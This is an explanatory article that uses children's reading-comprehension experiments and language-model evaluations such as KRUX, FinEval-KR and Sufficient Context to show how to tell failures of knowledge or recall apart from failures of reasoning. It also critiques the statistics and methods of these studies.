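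Barnes and colleagues point out that people tend to forget text they haven't understood, so better memory for stories may not be what young children mainly need. A six-year-old who can't see why anyone would want to be a turtle hears a meaningless remark and may have forgotten it 90 seconds later. In that case, the missing inference would have caused the forgetting. A test given after the episode can show whether the child remembers the remark and can make the inference, but not which failed first.

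### Facts that come to mind quickly

The second experiment gives some idea of how often recall was the problem. In the spoken test before the story, the researchers timed how long each child took to start answering. They counted an answer as fast if it came more than half a standard deviation sooner than the average for the child's age group, and as slow if it came more than half a standard deviation later. Comparing within age groups matters because younger children generally respond more slowly.

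Barnes and colleagues report that children were about twice as likely to use a fact they recalled quickly in an inference as one they recalled slowly. Their figure of 2.12 is an odds ratio, so the difference in percentages is smaller than "twice as likely" suggests. For example, if children used the slowly recalled facts 40% of the time, they would have used the quickly recalled ones 59% of the time. That would still be a large difference between facts the children had all learned, and it suggests that some apparent reasoning failures were failures of recall.

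For coherence inferences, the speed of recall made a reliable difference only up to the age of nine. Barnes and colleagues suggest that older children notice when a sentence makes no sense and search their memory until they find an explanation, so they still use facts they are slow to recall. Younger children may use a fact only if it comes to mind easily. For elaborative inferences, speed mattered between the ages of 10 and 13. Readers can follow the story without thinking about the colour of a coat, so even a good reader will probably think about it only if the blue bears come to mind unprompted.

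None of this proves that faster recall causes better inference. Some facts may be more striking than others, and a striking fact could be both quicker to recall and easier to connect with the story.

### Children who read well but understand poorly

In 2001 Kate Cain, Jane Oakhill, Marcia Barnes and Peter Bryant used the Gan procedure with a different group of children, seven- and eight-year-olds who read words as well as their classmates but understood much less of what they read. These children might have trouble with inferences because they have learned less from books, and the procedure can test that explanation.

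Cain's team screened 163 children at three English schools and chose 13 skilled and 13 less skilled comprehenders. The two groups matched in age, word-reading accuracy and ability to recognise written words, but were about two and a half years apart in comprehension. The experimenter taught the children 12 facts until they could recall every one aloud, then read them a story in six episodes. After the story, the skilled children remembered an average of 11.85 facts and the less skilled 11.77.

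Whenever a child failed to draw an inference, the experimenter asked a direct question, such as "Why did Dack wish he was a turtle?" The table gives the average conditional accuracy before and after these questions.

| Inference | Skilled comprehenders | Less skilled comprehenders |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, before | .627 | .359 |
| Coherence, after | .974 | .705 |
| Elaborative, before | .556 | .322 |
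| Elaborative, after | .962 | .751 |

Before the direct questions, the less skilled children drew far fewer inferences of both kinds, though they knew practically the same facts. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how well each child remembered the story's stated details and how many Gan facts the child still knew a week later.

Cain's team first excluded questions whose facts the child had forgotten. Next they separated out wrong inferences, where a child explained the story in some other way. For example, shoes on Gan have wings, so Dack and Tane can fly over a fence in one episode after putting theirs on, but one child said that they jumped. Such answers made up only 3% of the coherence failures in each group. For the remaining failures, the team checked whether the child had recalled the right part of the story. They counted the failure as one of reasoning if the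 child had, and as one of reading otherwise.

Of these remaining coherence failures, 37% in the less skilled group were reading failures, compared with 10% in the skilled group. The less skilled children also failed much more often overall. The averages imply that the 13 of them had roughly 18 reading failures and 30 reasoning failures, while the skilled children had roughly 3 and 25. Most failures in both groups were therefore reasoning failures, but reading failures account for most of the difference between the groups. With numbers this small, two or three forgetful children could change these results.

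### What a direct question changes

Cain's team had added the direct questions to find out whether the less skilled children could draw an inference once they knew one was needed. The questions nearly doubled these children's coherence score, from .359 to .705. Many of them evidently could draw the inference, but may not have noticed that Dack's wish needed explaining when they first heard it.

However, a direct question also repeats part of the story. A child who has forgotten the turtle hears about it again in "Why did Dack wish he was a turtle?", so the question repairs a reading failure as well as signalling that something needs explaining. By a rough count, direct questions corrected about 27 coherence failures in each group. Among the less skilled children, up to 18 of those could have been reading failures, which leaves at least 9 where a child already had both pieces of information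 and needed only the prompt. Among the skilled children, no more than 3 could have been reading failures, so the prompt alone must have corrected about 24. Good comprehenders therefore also fail to notice that an inference is needed, and the evidence for this is clearer in them than in poor comprehenders.

Cain and Oakhill (2014), in *Reading comprehension and vocabulary*, describe similar results with ordinary knowledge. In one of their earlier studies, poor comprehenders who had failed to draw an inference showed, when asked directly, that they had the knowledge it required. Less skilled adult readers behave similarly. When they read that an earthquake-like collapse spared only "the mint", they are less likely than skilled readers to work out without help which kind of mint is meant, but they can do so when prompted.

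Even after a direct question, the less skilled children missed about three in ten coherence inferences, although they could remember the needed facts after the story and had just heard the relevant part of the text again. These failures are the experiment's strongest candidates for true failures of reasoning, though a child may still not have thought of the needed fact at the right moment.

Barnes and colleagues came closer to ruling that out. In their second experiment, they asked the direct questions after the final memory test, when the children had recalled every relevant fact within the previous few minutes. Six- and seven-year-olds answered 71% of the coherence questions correctly, compared with 93% for the oldest children. The age differences on the original, indirect questions disappeared when the researchers adjusted for each child's score on the direct ones. They concluded that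 younger children have a basic difficulty combining information, even without a story to follow. The older children answered the direct questions almost perfectly, so the adjustment depends mostly on differences among the younger ones.

How often readers draw an inference is a poor measure of how hard it is. During the story, children of every age drew more coherence inferences than elaborative ones. When asked directly, they did better on the elaborative ones, and even the youngest got 86% of them right. Saying what a bear-fur coat looks like is easier than explaining a wish, but listeners have more reason to explain the wish when following a story.

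Even an indirect question may prompt a child to make an inference for the first time. *Developmental differences in children's generation of knowledge-based inferences* (2023) describes a method that avoids inference questions. Children aged 6, 8 and 10 listen to short stories containing clues, such as sand, a pier and water, and then say whether single words are related to the story. One word names what the clues imply ("seaside"), and another appeared in the story. A child who takes longer to accept "seaside" than the stated word probably made the connection only on hearing "seaside".

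### Later versions of the experiment

Barth, Daniel and colleagues (2021) ran the largest later test of the Gan method, reported in *The Role of Knowledge Availability in Forming Inferences*. They taught 14 Gan facts to 145 fifth- and sixth-graders at a rural school in the American Midwest; 87 were learning English as a second language and 58 spoke only English. All the children read at or above grade level. A computer played the facts and a seven-episode story through headphones.

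The English learners needed about one more attempt than the other children to learn all 14 facts. Just after the story, they recalled an average of 13.5 facts, compared with 13.8 for the other children. But during the story, they scored 6.3 out of 14 on coherence questions, compared with 7.8 for the others. The English learners also scored lower on elaborative questions, and the differences persisted when the researchers asked cued questions a week and a month later.

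Barth and colleagues conclude that the two groups retained the facts equally well at every stage. That is doubtful for the one-week test, where the English learners recalled 12.7 facts and the others 13.7. Their manuscript gives a standard deviation of 4.00 for the second group, which is impossible with an average of 13.7 and a maximum score of 14. The true figure cannot be much above 2, which would make the one-fact gap statistically significant. The result just after the story is safer, because the groups' recall differed by only a third of a fact then, which can hardly explain a difference of that size in coherence scores.

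The study also shows why it helps to check knowledge one question at a time. The researchers adjusted for each child's total recall instead of dropping the questions whose facts the child had forgotten. In their analysis of the cued questions just after the story, each additional fact recalled was associated with 1.5 more correct inferences. The test had only one inference question per fact, so recalling a fact could have helped with one inference at most. The estimate is imprecise, but children who remember more facts probably also listen better or try harder, and adjusting for total recall mixes those advantages with knowledge.

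*Error Patterns in the Knowledge-Based Inference-Making of Less Skilled Middle-Grade Readers* (Barth, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) is a smaller study that used real history instead of Gan. Seventeen struggling readers in grades 6 to 8 took part. One passage explained that wealthy Egyptians, who worried about having to work in the afterlife, were often buried with small model servants called shabtis. Students had to explain why anyone would want one. For two weeks, nine practised with a worksheet that had separate spaces for what the text said, what they already knew, and their conclusion. The other eight practised finding main ideas.

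Afterwards, the worksheet group left out the relevant part of the text less often when drawing a conclusion, but brought in more irrelevant material. The researchers compared the groups on 19 measures of error and found four significant differences. About one of the 19 would be significant by chance alone, and only the result for leaving out text would remain significant after a strict correction for this. The students took a general test on ancient Egypt, but it did not show whether each student knew the specific fact needed for each question. If a student left the space for background knowledge empty, they could have either not known the fact or failed to recall it. Teaching invented facts first reduces this ambiguity.

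The worksheet idea came from a 2013 study by Elbro and Buch-Iversen, in which two weeks of such lessons improved ordinary sixth-graders' inferences and their general reading comprehension. Since the worksheet prompts students to look for what they already know, the improvement is some evidence that teachers can reduce recall failures without teaching new facts.

### New facts and old knowledge

Children in the original experiments heard most Gan facts only once or twice. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that such facts may lack the connections of ordinary knowledge, a worry Willingham also had about hour-long lessons. Children may therefore fail to use a Gan fact where they would easily use a familiar one. Barth and colleagues similarly suggest that the English learners may have linked the new facts less strongly to the rest of what they knew.

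Facts about Gan may also be easier to use than ordinary knowledge. They are odd enough to be memorable, and the children learned them minutes before the story. After hearing about blue bears and skating turtles for a quarter of an hour, a child can easily guess that the story will draw on these facts, whereas a newspaper reader isn't told beforehand which facts will be relevant.

Children who recall the facts equally well at first can also differ in how firmly they remember them. A week after the 2001 experiment, the skilled comprehenders still knew 11.85 of the 12 facts on average, while the less skilled had dropped to 10.77. Cain's team did not time the children's answers, so the less skilled group may have been slower to recall the facts even on the first day. If so, part of what looks like weaker inference would be poorer access to knowledge.

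Cain and Oakhill's 2014 study of 83 ten- and eleven-year-olds supports the same conclusion. They compared vocabulary breadth, the number of words a child recognises, with depth, how much the child knows about each word. Depth helped predict how well children inferred a story's unstated settings and events, even after the researchers controlled for breadth. But one of the two depth tests, taken from an intelligence test, required children to say how two things are alike, such as a wheel and a ball or "first" and "last". This takes reasoning, so the result may partly reflect the ability that the Gan experiments were designed to separate from knowledge.

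## Giving the model the missing facts

With a language model, an evaluator can add the needed facts to the prompt instead of teaching them, then ask the question again. Suppose the model that answered that the crowd was applauding a good catch is given the Ruiz sentence again with the rule that runners may advance after a catch. If it now answers that a run scored, its first failure was probably a knowledge gap or a recall failure. If it repeats its first answer, it probably misread the sentence or failed to combine the rule with the runner on third.

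Putting a fact in the prompt fixes both knowledge gaps and recall failures, so this test can't distinguish between them. The test is also easier than the Gan test, because the fact is in the prompt when the model answers, while the children had to remember it.

### How KRUX builds its lists of facts

Alan Li, Yixin Liu and colleagues developed a detailed version of this test, called KRUX, in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. They used science questions rather than passages to read, but a wrong answer raises the same doubt about whether the model lacked knowledge or reasoned badly. KRUX has three steps:

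1. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model from 2025, answers a question, and the researchers save its chain of thought.
2. They give the chain back to DeepSeek-R1 with instructions to extract every fact, definition or mechanism in it. Each must be a sentence that stands alone and holds beyond this one question. Li and colleagues call these sentences knowledge ingredients.
3. They put the ingredients above the question and give both to a weaker model.

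In their conference slides, Li and colleagues use a question about why an AC motor needs a variable voltage when its supply frequency varies. One fact given to the weaker model is that the motor's speed depends on the frequency and the number of magnetic poles. Another is that induction motors work best at a constant ratio of voltage to frequency. DeepSeek-R1 answered that varying the voltage avoids saturation. Neither fact is about saturation, so the weaker model still has to connect it with the constant ratio.

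A list of ingredients could give away the answer, so Li and colleagues read the ingredients from 100 chains. They found none that referred to a particular answer option, revealed the answer or added anything that wasn't in the chain. They also extracted ingredients from the weaker model's own chain and gave those back to it. If the extractor had been adding facts or solution steps, the weaker model's score should have risen, but it barely changed.

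This second check shows that not just any list of sentences helps, but it is a poor test for leaked answers. A list from the weaker model's own chain can leak only that model's own answer, so the model's score would stay about the same. A list from DeepSeek-R1 would leak an answer that is much more likely to be right.

Some ingredients do seem to leak the answer. In one published example, the model must pick which of four structures is not involved in a therapy that uses a synthetic molecule, a Morpholino, to make cells skip a faulty section of a gene. R-loops are one of the options. The ingredients from the weaker model's own chain include "The process of using Morpholino to induce exon skipping does not involve R-loops," which answers the question regardless of what the manual check found in its sample.

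### What the facts changed

The main results come from GPQA, a set of 448 hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology with four options each. Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small models from 2024. They also trained a copy of each on DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought about maths and science to improve its reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Question alone | With its own ingredients | With DeepSeek-R1's ingredients |
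|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.27 | 34.24 | 47.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.13 | 29.06 | 43.57 |
| Qwen after reasoning training | 40.81 | | 54.46 |
| Llama after reasoning training | 39.43 | | 54.73 |

(The paper prints the same scores for the retrained models with no ingredients and with their own, so one of those labels may be a slip.)

DeepSeek-R1's ingredients raised Qwen's score by about 12 points and Llama's by about 15. Reasoning training alone helped less, and the retrained models gained another 14 or 15 points when given the ingredients. Each score with ingredients is averaged over five random orders of the list. The two original models gained about 9 points each on LabBench, a test of practical biology.

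Li and colleagues conclude that retrieving the right knowledge is a major bottleneck in scientific problem-solving. That seems right for these two models, though the size of the effect is less certain. The conclusion may not hold for stronger models. In the same paper, GPT-5 answered 82.4% of the GPQA questions correctly without ingredients, so there were far fewer errors that supplying facts could fix.

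### Science facts from maths training

Li and colleagues also trained copies of the two models on chains of thought about maths alone. These copies did better on GPQA too, scoring 39.47% for Qwen and 36.16% for Llama. Either the maths helped directly, since many science questions need calculation, or the copies got better at recalling science they already knew.

To test whether maths training had taught the models new facts, the researchers extracted facts from the maths-trained models' reasoning chains and turned each one into a multiple-choice question with five to seven options. On the facts used for GPQA, the original Qwen scored 72.3% and its maths-trained copy 73.0%. The original Llama scored 70.9% and its copy 68.9%. The copies had therefore not picked up these facts during their maths training.

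The researchers then gave the original models the ingredients from their maths-trained copies. On MMLU-Pro, a broader exam, Qwen's score rose from 59.03% with its own ingredients to 63.66% with the copy's, and Llama's rose from 47.73% to 53.91%. The original models could recognise most of the facts in a quiz but evidently hadn't produced the most useful ones when solving problems. In the memory experiments' terms, the facts were available but not accessible, and maths training made them more accessible.

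On GPQA, however, Qwen's score rose only from 34.24% to 36.93%, which could be chance on 448 questions. The maths-trained copies may also have supplied more than facts, because a better reasoner writes a better chain of reasoning, and some of its conclusions can end up in the list as general statements. For the Morpholino question, the maths-trained Qwen's list comments on all four answer options, while the original Qwen's mentions only R-loops. Better recall probably explains part of the gain on MMLU-Pro, but the experiment can't show how much.

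### The recovered share of errors

A gain of 12 points means more for a model that was already at 80% than for one at 35%, because the stronger model had fewer errors to fix. Dividing the gain by the original error rate allows for this:

recovered share = (accuracy with facts − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen on GPQA, this is (0.4719 − 0.3527) ÷ (1 − 0.3527) = 0.1192 ÷ 0.6473, or about 18%. For Llama it is about 21%. We can't safely conclude from this that 18% of Qwen's errors came from missing or unrecalled knowledge, or that the other 82% came from bad reasoning.

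Some of the remaining errors are knowledge failures, because the list was incomplete. DeepSeek-R1 gets some questions wrong and may leave out facts that the weaker model lacks. The list also depends on which model extracts it. When Li and colleagues used another model, Qwen3-30B, to extract ingredients from the same chains, Qwen2.5-7B's gain over using its own ingredients fell from 13.0 points to 8.5. The recovered share, measured from those baselines, fell from about 20% to 13%, even though the tested model's knowledge hadn't changed.

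Other errors remain because the model doesn't use what is in the prompt. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) examined 2,588 wrong answers that four small models gave despite having a passage containing the answer. For the largest, a 7B model from the same Qwen2.5 family, 61% of the wrong answers had no meaningful overlap with the passage, and another 24% were refusals. These percentages are rough because automated rules classified the errors. Ignoring a passage is a reading failure, so an evaluator who blamed every remaining error on bad reasoning would misdiagnose many of this model's errors.

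Added facts can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 35 of 100 questions correctly. The facts fix 17 of its 65 errors but distract it into missing 5 questions it had right, so it now scores 47. The formula gives 12 ÷ 65, or 18%, even though the facts fixed 26% of the errors. Reporting the fixed answers and the newly wrong ones separately avoids this problem.

If a model guesses among four options whenever it is stuck, both with and without the facts, the usual correction for lucky guesses leaves the recovered share unchanged. But if the facts rule out two of the options, the chance of a lucky guess rises from 25% to 50%, and the model can gain marks without understanding the question any better.

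Guessing distorts results more when an evaluator retests only the questions that a model got wrong. Suppose a model guesses on 80 four-option questions and gets 20 right. If it guesses again on the other 60, it will get about 15 right, and the facts will seem to have fixed a quarter of the errors. KRUX's main scores avoid this because the researchers retested every question. Their slides also describe removing questions that a model got right by chance and testing the rest with the ingredients in a new order.

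### Choosing facts is part of the reasoning

The main objection to the method is that whoever picks the facts does some of the model's work. An evaluator who supplies only the rule about advancing after a catch, out of baseball's long rulebook, has told the model that the runner matters. A model that knew the rule but never thought about the runner would then get the question right, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that it hadn't known the rule. Cain's team had a similar problem with direct questions, which revealed to children that Dack's wish needed explaining.

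DeepSeek-R1's list for the Morpholino question has nine sentences. One is that R-loops are not directly involved in splicing, the process the therapy alters. Another is that adding a polyA tail has nothing to do with exon skipping. Both are general statements, so they pass KRUX's rules, but a biologist explaining the therapy would have little reason to mention either. They are in the list because R-loops and the polyA tail are among the four answer options, which DeepSeek-R1 was working through. The two sentences make these options stand out, and the weaker model can simply choose between them.

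Li and colleagues accept that supplying key facts may narrow the search for an answer, so they describe their results as an upper bound that may overstate the benefit of recall alone. But an incomplete list of facts lowers the estimate, so the results aren't an upper bound on the role of knowledge.

One useful control is to add the same amount of true but irrelevant information. This shows whether a longer prompt changes the score by itself. If irrelevant facts distract a model, comparing its score with relevant facts to its score on the bare question will understate how much the relevant facts help. But the control doesn't address selection, because only the relevant list points to the solution.

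Mixing the needed facts with others is a better control for selection. In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng and colleagues (2026) first supplied only the facts that a model lacked for each question. On questions that required chaining facts from Wikipedia, Qwen-3 1.7B went from 17.1% correct to 90.9%, and GPT-4.1-mini from 49.8% to 93.7%. They then mixed in the missing facts from other questions, up to 500 questions' worth. On a stricter score that also required the model's reasoning to include every needed fact, Qwen-3 1.7B fell from 83.6% to 22.2%, while GPT-4.1-mini stayed at 70.8%.

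The fall suggests that the small model had relied heavily on having the relevant facts chosen for it. It may also have missed those facts because the prompt was very long, which would be a reading failure. Testing it with shorter lists of facts on the same topic would separate these explanations better, because the model would still have to choose among plausible facts but with little to read.

The benefit also depends on the task. In the same study, supplying missing facts about software functions raised GPT-4.1-mini's score on programming problems only from 48.0% to 49.2%. Llama-3.2 11B's score rose only from 32.6% to 34.0% even on the Wikipedia questions. The facts it received contradicted what it had learned, and it often failed to use them.

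Another way to avoid choosing facts for the model is to give it the whole source, so that no other model has to choose them either. *ListQA* (2026) did this with questions whose answers are structured lists. Every model improved greatly with the source page, and far more than it did from thinking before answering. Gemma 4 31B scored below GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite from memory but above both with the page, so its rank from memory alone would have been a poor measure of how well it reads. Even with the page, complex questions remained much harder than simple ones for the smaller models, but only slightly harder for the strongest. This is good evidence that missing or unrecalled facts caused most of the strongest models' extra trouble with complex questions.

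### When facts and reasoning steps work together

Even with perfect facts, "the share of errors due to knowledge" may have no single value. Suppose an evaluator can supply the needed facts, an outline of the reasoning steps, or both, and a model scores as follows:

| | No reasoning steps | Reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|
| No facts | 30% | 40% |
| Facts | 45% | 90% |

Together, the facts and the steps raise the score from 30% to 90%, a gain of 60 points. If the evaluator adds the facts first, they raise the score from 30% to 45%, so knowledge accounts for 15 of those points. If the evaluator adds the steps first, the facts then raise the score from 40% to 90%, so knowledge accounts for 50. For the same model and questions, the share of the gain attributed to knowledge is a quarter or five-sixths, depending on which kind of help comes first.

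This happens because many questions need both kinds of help. A model that lacks the rule about runners and also can't work through the play will fail if given only the rule or only the steps. Whichever help is added second therefore appears to have fixed the answer by itself.

One solution is to average the two orders. The facts then get (15 + 50) ÷ 2 = 32.5 points and the steps get (10 + 45) ÷ 2 = 27.5, which add up to 60. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide the proceeds of joint work. Of the 60 points, 35 appear only when the model has both kinds of help, and averaging splits them equally. The equal split is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't measure a true share for each kind of help, so reporting all four scores is more informative.

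*KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found much the same pattern in real models. Its questions look simple but depend on a complete set of facts. To compare groups of constellations, for instance, a model needs all 88 recognised constellations and must then sort and count them. Across 11 open models with 0.8 to 70 billion parameters, average accuracy was 31.9%. Supplying the complete set raised it to 33.9%, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 34.1%. Doing both raised it to 46.8%.

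Supplying the facts therefore raised scores by 2.0 points on its own and by 12.7 points when the models also reasoned step by step. A researcher who had tried only the facts would have concluded that knowledge hardly mattered, and trying only step-by-step prompts could have led to the same mistake about reasoning.

Order matters much less in KRUX. DeepSeek-R1's ingredients added 15.4 points to Llama's GPQA score before reasoning training and 15.3 after it. For Qwen, they added 11.9 before and 13.7 after. This may be because the models already wrote out some reasoning before that training, so they could use the facts straight away. Only a study that tests all four combinations, with and without the facts and with and without the training, can show whether the order matters.

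### Adding and removing financial knowledge

In *FinEval-KR*, Dou, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave models help in stages. They wrote 200 financial problems that each need a single formula. In one, the model must calculate the annual growth rate of a fund that cost 50,000 yuan at the start of 2022 and was worth 67,000 in April 2025. The problem includes several figures the solution doesn't need.

| Model | Question alone | With the relevant values | With the values and the formula |
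|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.0% | 72.4% | 85.9% |
| GPT-4o | 64.5% | 80.5% | 92.5% |

The table shows results for prompts that give more help from left to right. The researchers padded the less helpful prompts with irrelevant information so that length wouldn't explain the difference. They concluded that knowledge is necessary but not sufficient for solving these problems, since GPT-4o still got 7.5% wrong even when the prompt gave it everything it needed.

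Only the formula is background knowledge. The values are already in the question, so a model that improves when someone picks them out probably had a reading failure. This suggests that about half of each model's gain comes from fixing reading failures. Listing the values also removes an ambiguity in the fund problem. The list gives the period as 3 years, but the dates are closer to three and a quarter years apart. A model that used the longer period would get about 9.4% a year instead of the expected 10.24%, and would be marked wrong even though its period was more accurate. The formula adds 13.5 points for Qwen and 12.0 for GPT-4o, but the researchers tested it only after supplying the values, so its effect on its own is unknown.

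Dou and colleagues then tested 18 models on 9,782 problems that OpenAI's o1 had generated from finance textbooks. When a model got a problem wrong, a judge model identified the first faulty step and wrote down the knowledge that seemed to be missing. The model tried again with that knowledge in the prompt. The judge attributed the first error to missing knowledge if the model now succeeded or went wrong only at a later step, and to reasoning if it failed at the same step.

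From these verdicts the researchers calculated a reasoning score:

reasoning score = correct answers ÷ (all questions − errors blamed on knowledge)

GPT-4o had an accuracy of 0.685 and a reasoning score of 0.807. These scores imply that the judge attributed errors to missing knowledge on about 15% of all questions, or 48% of GPT-4o's errors. The same calculation gives 53% for DeepSeek-R1, one of the best models in the test, and between 40% and 55% for all 18 models.

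These figures don't fit well with the researchers' conclusion that reasoning, rather than knowledge, is now the main limit on the top models. The researchers point out that reasoning scores track accuracy closely, but the reasoning score is calculated partly from accuracy, so the two would tend to rise together anyway. Their knowledge score is based on the share of the dataset's distinct pieces of knowledge that a model missed, so it can be high even when missing knowledge causes half of the model's errors.

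However, the judge probably attributes too many failures to missing knowledge. The models get a second attempt only at questions they failed, so some will succeed through luck. The supplied knowledge can also point out the model's mistake. In one example, a model used a 6% annual interest rate where it needed the monthly rate, and the judge wrote that monthly payments require the monthly rate, "not the annual interest rate". A model that knew this but made a slip would fix its answer just as easily as one that had never learned it. Financial experts agreed with 93% of the judge's attributions, but this is weak evidence that the attributions are correct if the experts applied the same rule.

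### Does the prompt contain the answer?

Outside experiments, the facts in a prompt often come from a search system that finds documents and adds them to the user's question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. When the answer is wrong, the search may have missed the needed document, or the model may have failed to use it.

To separate these cases, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorted prompts by whether they contained enough information. It calls a context sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it. A grader can decide this without knowing the correct answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because that could be Paris, Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

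In that example, the definition relies on the reader to know that Marseille is in France and that no train runs there from Texas. A model can therefore fail for lack of ordinary knowledge even when the context is sufficient. A sufficient context can also contain a false answer, because the definition requires only a plausible one.

Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases, so the researchers used it to sort three larger sets of questions. It classified 55.4% of the contexts as insufficient in one set, Musique, whose questions require combining several facts. An evaluator who assumed those prompts contained the answers would have blamed the models for many errors they could hardly have avoided.

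The strongest models tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, usually answered correctly when the context was sufficient. They still made errors, some because they failed to combine the facts and some because the document conflicted with the official answer. The researchers couldn't determine the cause of many errors. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, had more trouble even with sufficient context.

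Models still correctly answered 35–62% of the questions whose context was insufficient. They could answer many of these from memory. They could also guess on yes-or-no questions, or recall one missing fact and find the others in the document. Some correct answers remained after the researchers removed questions that the models could answer without documents. Supplying some of the facts can therefore be enough when a model can recall the rest, so the benefit depends on what each model has already learned.

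Extra text can also make models overconfident. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of the questions when it had no documents, but only 52% when it had them. Some of the additional answers were right, but models with insufficient context often gave a wrong answer when they should have declined.

### Results from newer models

Several studies from late 2026 gave models documents, so their results are closer to those of Joren and colleagues than to KRUX. *VELD-QA* (2026) tested questions about long documents with visual material, giving models either only the pages they needed or three pages chosen by a search system. When those three included every needed page, GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than with the needed pages alone. When a needed page was missing, they scored 35 to 39 points lower. For these models, most of the loss came from information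 missing from the prompt.

Reading failures lowered older models' scores much more. When the prompt contained extra pages as well as every needed page, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.9 points lower than it did without the extra pages, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 25.9 points lower. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. An evaluator who only checked whether the answer was in the prompt would have mistaken these errors for reasoning failures.

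Models that run their own searches can also miss facts that are available to them. *Question's Gambit* (2026) traced 79 wrong answers from GPT-5.5. In only 3 cases, the model's searches found no document with the needed evidence. In 53, such a document appeared in the results but the model never opened or cited it. In the other 23, it opened or cited one and still answered wrongly. Supplying the evidence directly might fix many of the 53, but it would hide the model's failure to select it. Choosing which document to open requires judgement, as does deciding which baseball rule matters for Ruiz.

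On simpler questions, models make almost no errors once they have the right passage. In *MisleadQA* (2026), six models averaged 98.68% correct across 959 questions when the prompt contained only that passage. The average fell to 91.26% with the same passages but a different instruction about how to use them. The instruction alone made a difference of seven points, which is a reason to keep its wording fixed when comparing scores with and without facts.

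Users don't usually have an evaluator to tell them that a fact is missing. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) studied documents that give a term a special meaning. Models mostly followed the definition when the prompt included it, but without it, the confidence measures the paper tested gave little warning that anything was wrong.

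## Checking whether the model knows each fact before blaming its reasoning

Adding a fact to the prompt changes the question, and the choice of fact may give away part of the solution. An evaluator can instead leave the question unchanged and test the model's knowledge separately. For the Ruiz sentence, the evaluator would ask in fresh conversations whether a runner may advance after a catch and whether an inning continues after the second out. If the model gets both right but still answers that the crowd was applauding a good catch, it probably knew the rules.

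The planet Gan experiments used the same idea, except that the researchers taught the children the facts. Model evaluators usually work with what the model already knows. They split each question into the facts it needs, ask the model about each fact separately, and then calculate conditional accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the questions for which it knew every fact.

### Splitting accuracy by what the model knows

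Let K mean that the model knows all the facts a question needs. Its overall accuracy is then

P(correct) = P(K) · P(correct | K) + P(not K) · P(correct | not K)

where the upright bar means "given". P(correct | K) is the conditional accuracy.

Suppose that each question needs two facts, that the model knows each fact 80% of the time, and that knowing one makes it no likelier to know the other. It then knows both facts for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions. If it answers 75% of those correctly and 25% of the rest, its accuracy is

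0.64 × 0.75 + 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.48 + 0.09 = 0.57

The model got 43% of the questions wrong. On 16% of the questions (0.64 × 0.25), it knew both facts but still answered incorrectly. So it knew both facts in about 37% of its errors (16 ÷ 43).

Missing knowledge explains only part of the other 63% of errors. If the model learned every fact and then did as well on the questions where it had lacked one as on the others, its accuracy would rise from 57% to 75%. That would remove only 42% of all errors, because some of the questions with a missing fact were also too hard for it in other ways.

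The result also depends on whether the model tends to know related facts together. If it always knew both facts or neither, it would know both for 80% of the questions. Its accuracy would be 65%, and 57% of its errors would be on questions where it knew both facts. An evaluator therefore has to check the facts for each question, because multiplying the averages can give a very different answer.

### Joining two facts

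In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" for one failure that this procedure exposes. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) defines it as a model failing a question that needs two facts even though it answers correctly when asked about each. For example, to name the capital of Hamlet's country, a model has to connect Hamlet to Denmark, which researchers call the bridge, and then Denmark to Copenhagen.

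The gap is still easy to find in small models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B on 20 such chains. Together they answered 119 of 120 single-fact questions correctly, but only 35 of 60 combined ones. Their typical error was to give the bridge, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. This looks like a failure to join two facts, but losing track of the words "the capital of", which is a reading failure, would produce the same mistake.

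A model that answers straight away has to find the bridge and use it before it writes anything. According to earlier work reviewed in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), larger models show stronger signs of having found the bridge but are hardly any better at using it.

Training models to combine facts doesn't easily fix the problem either. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) trained a model on invented biographies of people with friends and enemies. The model answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly, but almost none of those that needed two facts. Adding training text that combined facts helped it answer new questions about the people in that text, but not about anyone else.

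Writing out the steps makes a large difference to whether a model can combine facts it knows. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 390 questions about historical dates, each needing between 2 and 11 facts. They counted a fact as known only if the model answered consistently across several wordings and answered the matching sub-question. With thinking mode off, Qwen3-8B had 32 failures on questions that needed four or more facts, all of which it knew. Turning thinking mode on fixed 23 of these failures. The prompt allowed up to four sentences of reasoning even with thinking off, so this compares a little reasoning with a lot.

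The same study shows that models with similar knowledge can differ greatly in how well they use it. Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepHermes 3 gave stable, correct answers to 88–90% of the fact probes. When they knew both dates and had to compare them, they failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the time, respectively. These rates come from only 17 to 25 questions per model, but training experiments support the distinction between knowing facts and using them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to practice questions, cut Qwen2.5-7B's failures on four-fact questions from 70% to 24% while its knowledge of the facts barely changed.

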